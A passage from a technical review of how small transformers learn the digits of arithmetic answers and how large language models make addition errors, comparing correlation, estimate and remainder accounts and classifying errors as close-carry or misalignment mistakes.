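- **Correct for guessing at each place.** This applies to loss as well as to error rates. The best guess may also use part of the input. In exact division, for example, Qiu and colleagues point out that if the dividend ends in 4 and the divisor is 6, the quotient must end in 4 or 9. Their network learned the units digit of the quotient faster than most of the others, probably because of such clues.
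- **Repeat the training with different seeds and give the order for each run.** If two places pass the threshold at the same checkpoint, or their errors differ by less than the sampling error, the result is a tie.
- **Change the order in which the network writes the digits.** Plain and reverse format are the minimum. Arrangements that put every place in every writing position, like the four that Zhao and colleagues used, separate the two influences completely.

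### An experiment that could settle the conflict

The most useful experiment would train one-layer and six-layer networks on the same two-operand sums with the same training settings, and record the teacher-forced loss and free-generation error for each digit at every checkpoint. If one-layer networks learned the units digit first and six-layer networks learned it last by the same measure, depth would be the cause. If the loss and the error rate gave opposite orders within the same network, the choice of measure would explain at least part of the conflict. If neither happened, the researcher would then change the other training settings one at a time.

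The design should also test the influence of the easy leading digit, for example by repeating the experiment with operands between 0 and 499. The sum then never reaches 1,000, and the leading digit can be anything from 0 to 9. A network that always wrote 4 in the hundreds place would be wrong 82% of the time, close to the 90% for always writing the same digit in either of the other two places. If networks learned the highest digits first with operands up to 999 but not with these smaller operands, the easy leading digit would be responsible for that order.

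Two depths, two operand ranges, two formats (plain and reverse) and ten seeds for each combination make 80 training runs. Quirke and Barez report that each of their one-layer experiments took a few minutes on a single modest graphics processor. The six-layer networks would take longer, but a small research group could easily run the whole experiment.

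## Testing why digits are learned in a given order

Zhao and colleagues propose that their networks learn digits from the highest place to the lowest because of correlations in the training data. In their account, training first fits the correlations between operands and answer that are easiest to learn, and learning one digit place makes a correlation at the next lower place usable. They measured these correlations, compared them with the networks' predictions, and then removed the training signal at one digit place at a time.

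At least two other accounts could explain a similar order. In the estimate account, the network gradually sharpens an estimate of the whole sum. In the remainder account, the network learns the lower digits late because the last digit of a column sum is hard to learn by gradient descent, the standard training method.

### How much one operand digit reveals

The correlation account relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits:

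H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a digit that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 has an entropy of 3.32 bits. The mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. It is zero when X and Y are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the same quantity calculated separately for each value of Z and then averaged, with common values counting for more.

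The next table shows what can be inferred about the carry-out and the answer digit from one of the two digits in a column, when both digits are random and there is no carry-in. Within each cell, the possible answer digits are equally likely.

| Known operand digit | Chance of a carry | Answer digit without a carry | Answer digit with a carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 to 9 | (never happens) |
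| 2 | 20% | 2 to 9 | 0 or 1 |
| 5 | 50% | 5 to 9 | 0 to 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 0 to 8 |

A carry occurs in 45% of all cases, which gives an uncertainty of 0.99 bits. Knowing one operand digit reduces this to 0.71 bits on average, so the digit gives about 0.28 bits of information on the carry-out. It gives no information on the answer digit, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 whatever the known digit is.

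The same operand digit becomes informative once the carry-out is known. For example, if one digit is 9 and there is no carry-out, the other digit must be 0 and the answer digit must be 9. On average, the uncertainty about the answer digit is 3.04 bits given only the carry-out and 2.61 bits given both the carry-out and one operand digit, so the operand digit provides 0.42 bits.

With four operands, as in the main experiments of Zhao and colleagues, each operand digit has less influence. By the same calculation, it provides 0.16 bits of information about the carry-out of the units column, and only 0.05 bits about the answer digit once that carry-out is known.

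### From one column to a learning order

Theorem 3.1 in the paper by Zhao and colleagues extends this pattern to whole sums of four operands drawn evenly from 0 to 999. It has three parts:

- The hundreds digit of an operand provides some information about the thousands digit of the answer.
- No single operand digit provides any information about the hundreds, tens or units digit of the answer.
- At each of these three places, an operand digit does provide information about the answer digit at the same place once the carry-out from that place is known.

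The first part holds because changing an operand's hundreds digit from 0 to 9 adds 900 to the total, which often takes it past a multiple of 1,000. The proof also covers the operand's tens and units digits, but their influence is tiny. The mutual information with the thousands digit is about 0.16 bits for the hundreds digit, 0.001 for the tens and 0.00001 for the units.

The second part holds because adding a random digit to any number makes every last digit of the result equally likely. Knowing one operand's digit still leaves three random digits in the column, so every answer digit remains equally likely, with or without a carry from the column below. The proof of the third part uses a column with no carry-out, where the answer digit can be 0 if an operand digit is 0, but not if it is 9.

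The proposed sequence starts with the thousands digit, the only digit of the answer that correlates with any single operand digit. This digit is the carry out of the hundreds column. Once a network predicts it well, the operands' hundreds digits become informative about the answer's hundreds digit. To get that digit exactly right, the network also needs the carry from the tens column, which makes the operands' tens digits informative, and so on down to the units.

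The theorem proves that these links exist in the data, but not that gradient descent uses them, or uses them in this order. It also covers only one operand digit at a time. Together, the four units digits fully determine the units digit of the answer, with no carry needed, although any three of them give no information about it.

In multiplication, unlike addition, a single digit provides information about the units digit of the answer, since an even digit always gives an even product. For two random digits, the mutual information between one of them and the units digit of their product is about 0.68 bits, compared with zero for their sum. If networks learn correlations with single digits first, they should learn the units digit early in multiplication and late in addition. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern even when the addition task had only two operands, so that the units digit depended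 on two digits in both tasks.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, also argue that networks learn the easiest patterns first, but they define "easy" differently. They measure how often a few input digits give the right output digit when all the other input digits are set to zero. They fine-tuned two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, to multiply numbers of three to five digits. The models got the first and last digits of the product right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy fell to about 10% in the middle. A few input digits are enough to predict the first and last digits well.

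The measure used by Deng and colleagues gives the wrong order for the addition networks of Zhao and colleagues. With four operands, the four units digits always give the correct units digit of the answer, while the four hundreds digits alone give the correct thousands digit in only 85% of sums. This measure therefore ranks the units digit as easier than the thousands digit, but the networks learned the units digit last. The claim that networks learn easy patterns first predicts an order only once someone has chosen a measure of ease, and the two measures give different orders for addition.

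### Tracking mutual information in the network

Zhao and colleagues estimate the same quantities from the network's predictions at each checkpoint. For the thousands digit, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each test sum, record the probability the network gives to every possible token at the thousands place.
2. Group the sums by the hundreds digit of the first operand and average the probabilities within each group.
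3. Measure how much each group's average differs from the average over all sums, and combine the differences in proportion to the size of the groups.

As a formula,

Î = Σₓ p(x) × KL(p̄(· | x) ‖ p̄(·))

where p̄(· | x) is the average prediction for sums in which the operand digit is x, and p̄(·) is the overall average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the network ignores the operand digit, all the averages are the same and the estimate is zero. For the lower places, the researchers carry out the calculation separately for each value of the carry-out and average the results.

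They compare these estimates with the values in a million training examples. As training continues, the estimate for each digit place rises to the value in the data, and the training loss drops sharply at the same times. In one run, measured every 2,000 steps, the transitions they mark come at about 2,000, 40,000 and 176,000 steps. In multiplication, the estimates reach the data values first for the digits near the two ends of the product.

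This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any network that learns to predict a digit correctly will show the same mutual information as the data, however it learned to do so. All three accounts predict that mutual information and error will change at the same time, so the correlation account would gain more support if the mutual information at a place rose before the error there fell. The mutual information could rise first because a network that used only one operand digit and the carry-out could match the data value for the units digit while still getting most units digits wrong.

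The estimate also does not measure whether the predictions are correct. If a network always gave a digit one too high, writing 0 in place of 9, its mutual information would match the data exactly, but its error rate would be 100%. The digit-wise errors are therefore necessary as well.

The main measurements use the local carry, which is the carry a column would produce without any carry-in, but the theorem uses the actual carry. In 445 + 555, the tens column has a local carry of 0 because its digits sum to 9, but its actual carry is 1. With four random operands, the two differ in 13.5% of sums at the tens and about 15% at the hundreds. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the actual carry in a new training run and found the same order and the same agreement with the drops in loss, so this choice does not seem to affect their conclusion.

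In both versions, the researchers calculate the carry themselves and use it to sort the test sums. They acknowledge that the measurements do not show that the network represents a carry. They also sorted the sums by the next higher digit of the answer. In the data, this makes an operand digit no more informative about the tens or units digit, because the random digits in the column above hide the carry. A network that reads the higher digit must therefore combine it with the operand digits in that column to recover the carry.

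### Removing the training signal at one place

If learning each digit depends on what the network learned at higher places, disrupting a higher digit during training should prevent the network from learning the lower ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this in two ways. In some runs, they replaced one digit of every training answer with a random digit, drawn from 0 to 3 for the thousands and from 0 to 9 for other places. In others, they kept all the answers correct but set the loss for one digit to zero, so that mistakes there had no effect on the weights.

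| Format | Change during training | What happened at the other places |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | Random thousands digit | Hundreds, tens and units stayed at the guessing rate |
| Reverse | Random hundreds digit | Tens error stayed above 20%; the network did not learn the units |
| Reverse | Random tens digit | The network learned the other three places |
| Reverse | Random units digit | The network learned the higher places without difficulty |
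| Reverse | No loss on the thousands digit | Hundreds, tens and units errors stayed near 90% |
| Reverse | No loss on the hundreds digit | Tens and units errors stayed near 90%; thousands improved but remained unreliable |
| Plain | Random thousands digit | Hundreds, tens and units stayed at the guessing rate |
| Plain | Random hundreds digit | The network learned the tens and units about five times more slowly |

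The clearest result comes from setting the loss on the thousands digit to zero in reverse format. The network then failed to learn the other three digits over 800,000 steps, although the only change from ordinary training was that it got no feedback on the thousands digit. Every target is correct, which avoids a possible objection to the test with random digits, that impossible targets add noise to every weight update and disturb learning in general. The thousands digit also comes last in reverse format, so it is never part of the input when the network predicts the lower digits.

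Random hundreds digits had a milder effect in plain format. The network learned the tens digit after about 125,000 steps and the units digit after about 200,000, compared with 25,000 and 40,000 in ordinary training. Correct hundreds digits thus speed up learning of the tens and units digits but are not required for it.

This delay is a reason for caution about the runs in reverse format. If the loss of feedback also slowed learning fivefold in those runs, the transition that normally came at about 176,000 steps would come at about 880,000, after the experiment ended at 800,000. Zhao and colleagues' runs may therefore be too short to show that the network would never learn the units digit. A fivefold delay would not so easily explain the failure to learn the hundreds digit, which the network learns much earlier in ordinary training.

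The run with random tens digits is hard for the correlation account to explain. In the proposed sequence, a network learns about the carry into the tens by predicting the tens digit, and this helps it learn the units digit. With random tens digits, the network could not learn about the carry this way, yet it still learned the units digit. It might have learned about the carry from the rarer sums in which a carry from the units also changes the hundreds digit. Even so, the result counts against a strict sequence in which learning each digit depends on learning the next higher one.

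Two results from the runs that changed the hundreds digit also need explaining. The tens error fell further when the hundreds digits were random than when they were left out of the loss, although random digits cannot teach the network anything useful. This might be due to differences in training length or variation between runs. The thousands digit was unreliable when the hundreds digit was left out of the loss. This may be because, in free generation, the network has to continue from a hundreds digit that it never learned to write.

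Zhao and colleagues do not report error bars across random seeds for these experiments. The large effects, such as errors near 90% at three places, are unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences between interventions are harder to trust without repeated runs.

### Is the network sharpening an estimate?

Zhao and colleagues also measured the error in the network's whole answer. For reverse-format training, they subtracted the network's answer from the true sum and pooled the differences within each of three periods: steps 1,000 to 1,800, steps 8,000 to 12,000 and steps 60,000 to 64,000. In each period, the errors roughly followed a normal distribution centred near zero, and the spread shrank over time. The ranges on their charts narrow from ±800 to ±100 and then to ±20.

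In a plain-language account of the work, Yiqiao Zhong (2026), one of the paper's authors, compares this to an approximation algorithm that first finds the rough range of the answer and then refines it. But Zhong finds the correlation explanation of the learning order more convincing.

A network that learned separate digits from the highest down would also produce bell-shaped errors that narrow during training, so the shrinking spread doesn't show that the network estimates the total. Suppose a network has learned the thousands digit and guesses the other three digits at random. Its error is then the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 999, and such errors form a triangular distribution with a standard deviation of about 408. The standard deviation falls to about 41 when the network also learns the hundreds digit, and to about 4 when it learns the tens digit. A normal curve fits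 a triangular distribution well, with an R² of about 0.97.

A network that estimates the total and one that learns each digit separately should make different errors near round numbers. If the true total is 1402, an estimate might be 1397, which is only 5 too low but has the wrong hundreds and tens digits. A network that has learned the thousands and hundreds digits separately would write an answer between 1400 and 1499, even if it guessed the last two digits. To tell which kind a network is, a researcher could count how often its small errors cross a multiple of 10 or 100. An estimate that is off by 5 should cross a multiple of 10 about half the time.

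The digit-wise errors provide evidence against the simplest form of the estimate account. The two network variants that never learned the units digit still learned the tens digit, which a normally distributed estimate cannot easily explain. An estimate imprecise enough to get the units digit wrong 85% of the time has a standard deviation of about 2.7, so it should also get the tens digit wrong about 21% of the time. A tens error well below 21% would mean that the network could determine which group of ten the total belonged to, but not where in the group it fell.

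To get the tens digit right, these networks must have computed the carry from the units column. That means they computed whether the four units digits added up to at least 10, 20 or 30, but could not produce the last digit of the same sum. The carry depends only on which of those thresholds the sum reaches, while the last digit is the remainder when the sum is divided by 10.

### Are remainders hard to learn?

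The last digit of a column sum is its remainder after division by 10, or the sum modulo 10. When the sum rises from 9 to 10, the remainder falls from 9 to 0, so a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Sums of 0, 10, 20 and 30 also all have the same remainder.

Some theory supports the idea that gradient descent handles such functions badly. *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) studies a network trained to multiply a number by an unknown constant and give the remainder modulo a prime p. The paper proves that when p is large, the gradient is almost the same whatever the constant is, so it contains very little information about which function to learn. However, the modulus for digits, 10, is small, and column sums use addition, so this result is an analogy, not proof that units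 digits are hard.

The number of terms may matter more than the size of the modulus. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, trained transformers to add 16 numbers modulo 257. With ordinary training, only 1.3% of answers were within 0.5% of the modulus of the correct value, about what guessing would achieve. The figure rose to 99.8% when they added many sums of mostly zeros to the training data and a loss term that discouraged a useless default answer. A network trained on sums of 64 numbers first became accurate on those with few nonzero terms.

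*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues more generally that transformers trained from scratch struggle to learn a target when many parts of the input must be combined before any of them helps predict it. The units digit of a four-operand sum is a small example, because knowing three of the operands' units digits doesn't help predict it without the fourth.

Remainders seem to be no great obstacle when there are two operands. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* describes a six-layer network, with the same embedding size as the main network of Zhao and colleagues, that learned to add two four-digit numbers modulo 100 with 100% accuracy from 100,000 training examples. The answer contains only the tens and units digits of the sum, so the network had no higher digits in the answer to help it.

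A network could in principle memorise this task, because the answer depends only on the last two digits of each operand, which gives 10,000 combinations. But the same kind of network also reached 100% accuracy modulo 101, where the answer depends on all four digits of both operands, and those have far too many combinations to memorise from 100,000 examples.

The modulo-100 result is also evidence against the correlation account. By the argument behind the theorem, no single operand digit provides any information about either digit of the answer, so the network had no easy correlation to start from, but it still learned the task perfectly. Learning the lower digits therefore does not generally require a highest digit that correlates with the operands, though it may in practice when there are four operands.

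Gopalani and Hu provide evidence about what causes the delay in a different task, in which a network added pairs of neighbouring numbers in a list modulo 17. Increasing the attention to the relevant numbers tenfold from the start of training shortened the loss plateau, and reducing this attention lengthened it. When they retrained the network with its attention and embeddings fixed at their final values, it learned the task without a significant plateau. Fixing the feed-forward block instead did not help.

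In this task, finding the right inputs was therefore slower to learn than calculating the remainder from them. Low mutual information between each input and the answer may explain why. The numbers in the list run from 1 to 16, so knowing one of the two relevant numbers rules out only one of the 17 possible answers, which provides about 0.09 bits of information. Attending to only one of them barely improves the prediction, so the network has little initial signal to guide its attention. If the same applies to addition, the correlation and remainder accounts partly describe the same difficulty.

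The scratchpad experiments of Zhao and colleagues fit this combined explanation. Without intermediate work, their standard network needed about 60,000 steps to learn four-operand addition. It needed 10,000 when it first grouped the operands' digits by place, and only 1,000 when it also wrote out the column sums. With the column sums, it learned the hundreds, tens and units almost at the same time. Grouping the digits makes the relevant inputs easier to find. A column sum such as 21 also puts the local carry, 2, directly before the last digit, 1, which is the conditional link that the correlation account requires. The experiment cannot show which of these changes matters more.

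### Weighing the accounts

The table compares the three accounts with the results that bear on them most directly.

| Result | Correlation account | Estimate account | Remainder account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thousands digit comes first | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted, since it depends on size |
| The hundreds, tens and units follow in that order | Predicted | Predicted | Not explained |
| Without feedback on the thousands, the network does not learn the lower digits | Predicted | Predicted | Fits only if learning the thousands helps with remainders |
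| With random tens digits, the network still learns the units | Counts against a strict sequence | Some delay expected | Fits |
| Errors in the whole number narrow | Fits | Predicted | Fits if the higher digits come first |
| Some variants learn the tens but not the units | Not explained | Counts against it | Not explained |
| Two-operand sums modulo 100 reach 100% | Counts against it as a general rule | Little bearing | Fits only if the difficulty begins with more terms |

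The estimate account also predicts the failure without feedback on the thousands digit. Because the hundreds digit repeats every 1,000, an estimate that is wrong by several hundred is almost useless for predicting it, though it still helps predict the thousands digit. Without feedback on the thousands digit, training would do little to produce a rough estimate that the network could later refine.

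The remainder account explains why the lower digits are learned slowly as a group, but it doesn't explain their order. Each lower digit is a remainder, and the units digit is the simplest because it has no carry-in. If remainders were the only difficulty, the network should learn the units digit before the tens and hundreds.

The correlation account fits the most results, including that networks learn the units digit early in multiplication. However, the sequence that Zhao and colleagues propose is too strong. Learning higher digits can make lower ones much easier to learn, but the help doesn't have to come from the digit directly above, and networks can sometimes learn lower digits without it.

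Giving the network the carries would test the account more directly. A researcher could write the correct carry-out of every column before the answer and set the loss on the thousands digit to zero. If the lower digits depend on the thousands digit because the network learns about carries from training on it, the network should now learn the lower digits without that training. If their accuracy still stayed near 90%, training on the thousands digit must help in some other way, perhaps by helping the network learn where to find the operands. A control run with random numbers in place of the carries would show whether the extra tokens had any effect of their own.

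A second experiment could remove the loss on the thousands digit once the network had learned it. If the network still learned the lower digits at the usual speed, it would have needed training on the thousands digit only to get started. If learning stopped, the lower digits would depend on continued training on the thousands digit.

The existing interventions show that, in the reverse-format runs, feedback on the thousands digit affects whether the network learns the other digits within 800,000 steps. But this effect on training doesn't establish how the finished network adds. It might calculate the total from the highest place down, or work out every column at the same time. It might also have relied on the thousands digit only during training, and now add from the units up using the carries.

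## Reading the size and position of wrong digits

A digit-wise error rate counts wrong digits but doesn't record what the network output instead. For 347 + 285 = 632, the answers 532 and 932 are each wrong only in the hundreds digit. Missing the carry from the tens would produce 532, but no simple mistake with a carry would produce 932. The size of an error and the columns around it are therefore evidence about how a network adds, and researchers can collect it both during and after training.

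In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) use such evidence to classify the mistakes of large language models. In most of the wrong answers they examined, the model either got a carry slightly wrong or misaligned the operands.

### Classifying an answer by its first mistake

The classification depends on the column total, which is the column sum plus the carry-in. Totals of 9 and 10 lie on either side of the threshold for a carry. In a close-carry error, the model seems to have carried at a total of 9 or failed to carry at a total of 10. The test has five steps:

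1. If the model's answer and the correct one differ in length, add zeros on the left of the shorter one.
2. Compare them from left to right and stop at the first wrong digit.
3. Subtract the correct digit from the model's digit.
4. Work out the correct column total one place to the right, where any carry would have come from.
5. Count a close-carry error if the difference is +1 and that total is 9, or if the difference is −1 and that total is 10.

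Suppose a model answers 4627 + 3178 with 7705 instead of 7805. The first wrong digit is in the hundreds, and it is 1 too low. In the tens column, 2 + 7 plus a carry from the units makes 10, so this is a close-carry error. An answer of 7905 would fail the test because its hundreds digit is 1 too high, and a tens total of 10 fits only a digit that is 1 too low. With random digits, about 9.5% of columns total 9 and about 9.5% total 10. In each case only one of the nine possible wrong digits fits, so a random wrong digit would pass the test only about 2% of the time.

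The comparison runs from left to right because language models write the most significant digit first, and an early mistake can affect later digits. If a network writes the digits in reverse order, the comparison should start at the units digit.

In a misalignment error, the model seems to have added the operands with one of them shifted. To find these errors, a program shifts one operand by up to ten places, adds the numbers again, and checks whether at least the first six digits of the model's answer match the shifted sum. For example, 482913 + 371625 = 854538. Moving the first operand one place to the left gives 4829130 + 371625 = 5200755, so an answer that starts with 520075 counts as a misalignment. Bie and colleagues require only six matching digits because models often make more mistakes later in an answer. A random answer would match one of the 20 shifted sums about 0.002% of the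 time.

The test is less reliable for large shifts. When one operand moves seven places or more, the shifted sum usually starts with that operand's first six digits. The test excludes answers that copy a whole operand, but an answer that copies only the beginning of one would then count as misaligned. This probably affects few results, since the most common shifts for most of the models were one and three places.

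Bie and colleagues first set aside "runaway" answers, which are at least 50% longer than the correct sum, then test the rest for misalignment and close carries, in that order. The order of these last two tests matters little, because only 543 answers met both criteria, while 8,081 met only the misalignment criterion and 9,347 only the close-carry criterion.

A close-carry error may change a single digit, but about nine in ten digits of a misaligned answer are wrong. If one answer in a hundred is misaligned, the error rate at every place rises by about 0.9 percentage points, so a researcher who saw only the error rates might conclude that the model had some difficulty with every column.

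### Results for models from 2024 and 2025

Bie and colleagues asked each model to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer. They used 100 problems for every length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 per model. When a response contained several numbers, they leniently scored the one closest to the correct sum. As the numbers grew longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

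| Model | Released | Errors that fit a close carry or a misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 55.6% |

Models with similar percentages can fail in different ways. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignments. The percentages also combine sums of all lengths, so they mainly describe long sums, where the models made most of their mistakes.

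Newer models are much better at arithmetic. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, has models compute seven products five times each, the largest being 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested several models from late 2025 and 2026 on Yang and colleagues' Number Cookbook benchmark. On numbers longer than the benchmark's normal range, Gemini 3 scored 63.4% with minimal reasoning and 85.0% with extended reasoning, which used 21 times as many tokens. GPT-5.4 answered 40.2% of these longer problems fully correctly but got 65.2% of the digits right.

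These results cover multiplication or a mixture of many number tasks. Neither source sorts addition errors by type, so the results can't show whether newer models' remaining mistakes are still close carries and misalignments. Bie and colleagues' percentages are best read as describing models from 2024 and 2025.

### How tokens shift the operands

GPT-5 added numbers more accurately when the number of digits in them was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so the last group may have only one or two. For example, it splits 482913 into 482 and 913, but 4829137 into 482, 913 and 7. GPT-5 therefore seems to make more mistakes when the operands end in a short token.

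The pattern of misalignments supports a link to tokens. Bie and colleagues plotted the misalignment rate against length and found a clear cycle of three for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which all appear to use three-digit tokens. They found no cycle for the Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use one token per digit. The operand most often shifted by exactly one token, which was three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one place for Gemini and Gemma.

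However, the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens are not necessarily worse. The difficulty may come from mixing tokens of different lengths.

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, had already found a strong effect of this kind in older models. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add numbers of seven to nine digits. Putting commas in the numbers makes the tokenizer group digits from the right, so 8302080 becomes 8, 302 and 080 instead of 830, 208 and 0. Commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators worked about as well, so the grouping mattered more than the commas themselves.

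Without commas in the numbers, GPT-3.5 did especially badly when the answer was longer than either operand, getting only 8.25% of these sums right. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, the operands start with the tokens 830 and 352, but the answer starts with 118, whose digits are one place higher. In almost all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong, often by more than one.

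The short token at the end of the operands explains GPT-5's cycle of three better than this mismatch does. Adding two random numbers of equal length produces an extra digit about 60% of the time, whatever the length, so the mismatch alone would not make accuracy rise at every third length.

Nearly all of GPT-3.5's other errors were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token would arrive. For models with three-digit tokens, an unusually high error at one digit place may therefore reflect the tokenizer. A researcher can check this by scoring each length separately and recording each digit's position within its token.

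### Errors that are small in digits but large in value

If a model only estimated the total, its wrong answers would be numerically close to the right ones. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) tested this by asking Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers with a total below 1,000. Most of the errors in 5,000 sums were multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, which was often not the units digit. GPT-4o made similar errors when it added 15 numbers.

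If the correct answer is 833, such a model is more likely to write 823 than 831, although 831 is closer in value. A mistaken carry would produce this pattern, unlike a single noisy estimate of the total, because a mistaken carry can change one digit and leave the others correct.

Levy and Geva also trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's activations. They fed single numbers to the models. Probes that predicted each base-10 digit separately recovered every digit of, on average, 91% of the numbers from Llama 3 8B and 92% from Mistral 7B. Probes that predicted the whole value directly recovered less than 1%. This shows that the activations contain separate digits, though they may also contain a rough value.

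Some errors suggest that models use the approximate size of the total. Baeumel and colleagues looked at what models wrote after getting the first digit of 246 + 155 = 401 wrong. After a 3, the models tended to write 91, giving 391, which is 10 too low. The correct remaining digits, 01, would have given 301, which is 100 too low. When the models wrongly started the answer to 256 + 142 = 398 with a 4, they tended to write 400.

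Multiplication produces a different pattern. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Errors of 2 or 4 were therefore much more common than errors of 1, as if the model had computed whether the digit was odd or even but not its exact value. The error rate for the tens digit alone would not show this pattern. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma models of similar size.

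### Independent failures

Off-by-one errors in addition have several possible explanations. Bie and colleagues propose a simple statistical one. A model gets every ordinary column right but fails at each close carry with the same probability p, whatever happened in the other columns. If a sum has n close carries, the chance of a correct answer is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, a sum with 15 close carries would come out right 46% of the time.

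To test this, Bie and colleagues chose sums with exactly 15 close carries, which usually had about 75 digits. For each model, they set p to match its overall accuracy on these sums, so the evidence comes from the position of the first error. If failures are independent, the chance that a model handles exactly i close carries correctly before its first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The observed distribution was often close to this, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models failed at the last close carry less often than the formula predicts.

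A single value of p is probably too simple. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests three versions of a model on sums with different patterns of carries. The models got 96.8% to 100% of the sums right when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits only looked likely to produce a long chain of carries. If most columns in the full-length chains summed to 9, each would be a close carry, and the formula would make these the hardest sums. The comparison is not exact, because these models write out their working. A regular pattern such as 999999 + 1 may also be easy to recognise, so test sets should include cascades with varied digits.

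### Looking one column ahead

The independent-failure model describes how errors combine but doesn't explain why close carries are difficult. A possible reason is the one-column lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues propose, which makes a random choice when the next column's digits sum to 9.

They tested this on three-digit sums with Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, which write one digit per token. The next table shows how often each model got the hundreds digit right on the five test sets.

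| Model | Tens sum to 9, carry from units | Tens sum to 9, no carry from units | The other three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 80% | 99% to 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 68% | 75% | 96% to 99% |

The errors are concentrated where the lookahead account predicts, but the models are more accurate on the two difficult sets than that account can explain. A procedure that ignores the units column cannot distinguish these sets. If it carries in 70% of such sums, it will be right 70% of the time when there is a carry and 30% of the time when there isn't. However often it carries, the two accuracies must add up to about 100%. For these three models, they add up to 148%, 174% and 143%, so some information from the units column must affect the hundreds digit.

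Baeumel and colleagues also used probes to see which digits of the answer were represented in the models while they wrote the hundreds digit. The probes identified the units digit less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the models disregard the units column at this point. But detecting a carry only requires information about whether the operands' units digits add up to 10 or more, not the units digit of the answer, and the operand digits' approximate sizes would often be enough. A probe for that carry would be a more direct test.

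The account's limit on accuracy is also too low. With random digits, it is 95% for the first digit, but Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%.

Llama 3 writes a three-digit answer as a single token, so Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums and looked at the last digit of the first token, which is the thousands digit. The 70-billion-parameter version got this digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% with a direct carry and 48% with a cascade. Strict lookahead explains the low score on cascades but not the drop from 79% to 67%. With only 100 sums per set, that drop could be partly due to chance.

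### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models estimate each carry on a continuous scale and then round it down. They call the exact value on this scale the carry potential. If r₁ is the column sum one place to the right, r₂ the one after that, and so on, the carry potential is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry, 1.

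In this account, the model's estimate of Φ includes a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. The model gets the carry wrong when the error pushes the estimate past a whole number. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of this is approximately

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The two terms cover a carry that is too low and one that is too high. With σ = 0.05, the error is practically zero at Φ = 1.51 but 34% at Φ = 1.02. Plotted against Φ, the error rate is high near each whole number and low in between, which Wen and colleagues compare to the outline of a bathtub.

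The formula was tested on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Each answer stopped at the first wrong digit, so earlier mistakes could not cause later ones. The error rates had the expected shape, and the best fit gave σ = 0.05 with an R² of 0.80. The same shape appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The noise grew with more operands, to σ = 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. The first and last digits of the answer did not follow the pattern.

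But the fitted noise is too small to explain all the errors. With σ = 0.05 and random digits, the formula gives an average error of about 4% per digit. If errors at different places were independent, the ten digits that depend on a carry would all be right about 66% of the time. Qwen3-4B got only 28% of its answers completely right. At the place Wen and colleagues studied most closely, 93% of the wrong digits were off by one, so most of the extra errors are probably carry mistakes too. The noise may be greater at some places, or some carries may fail even when Φ is far from a whole number.

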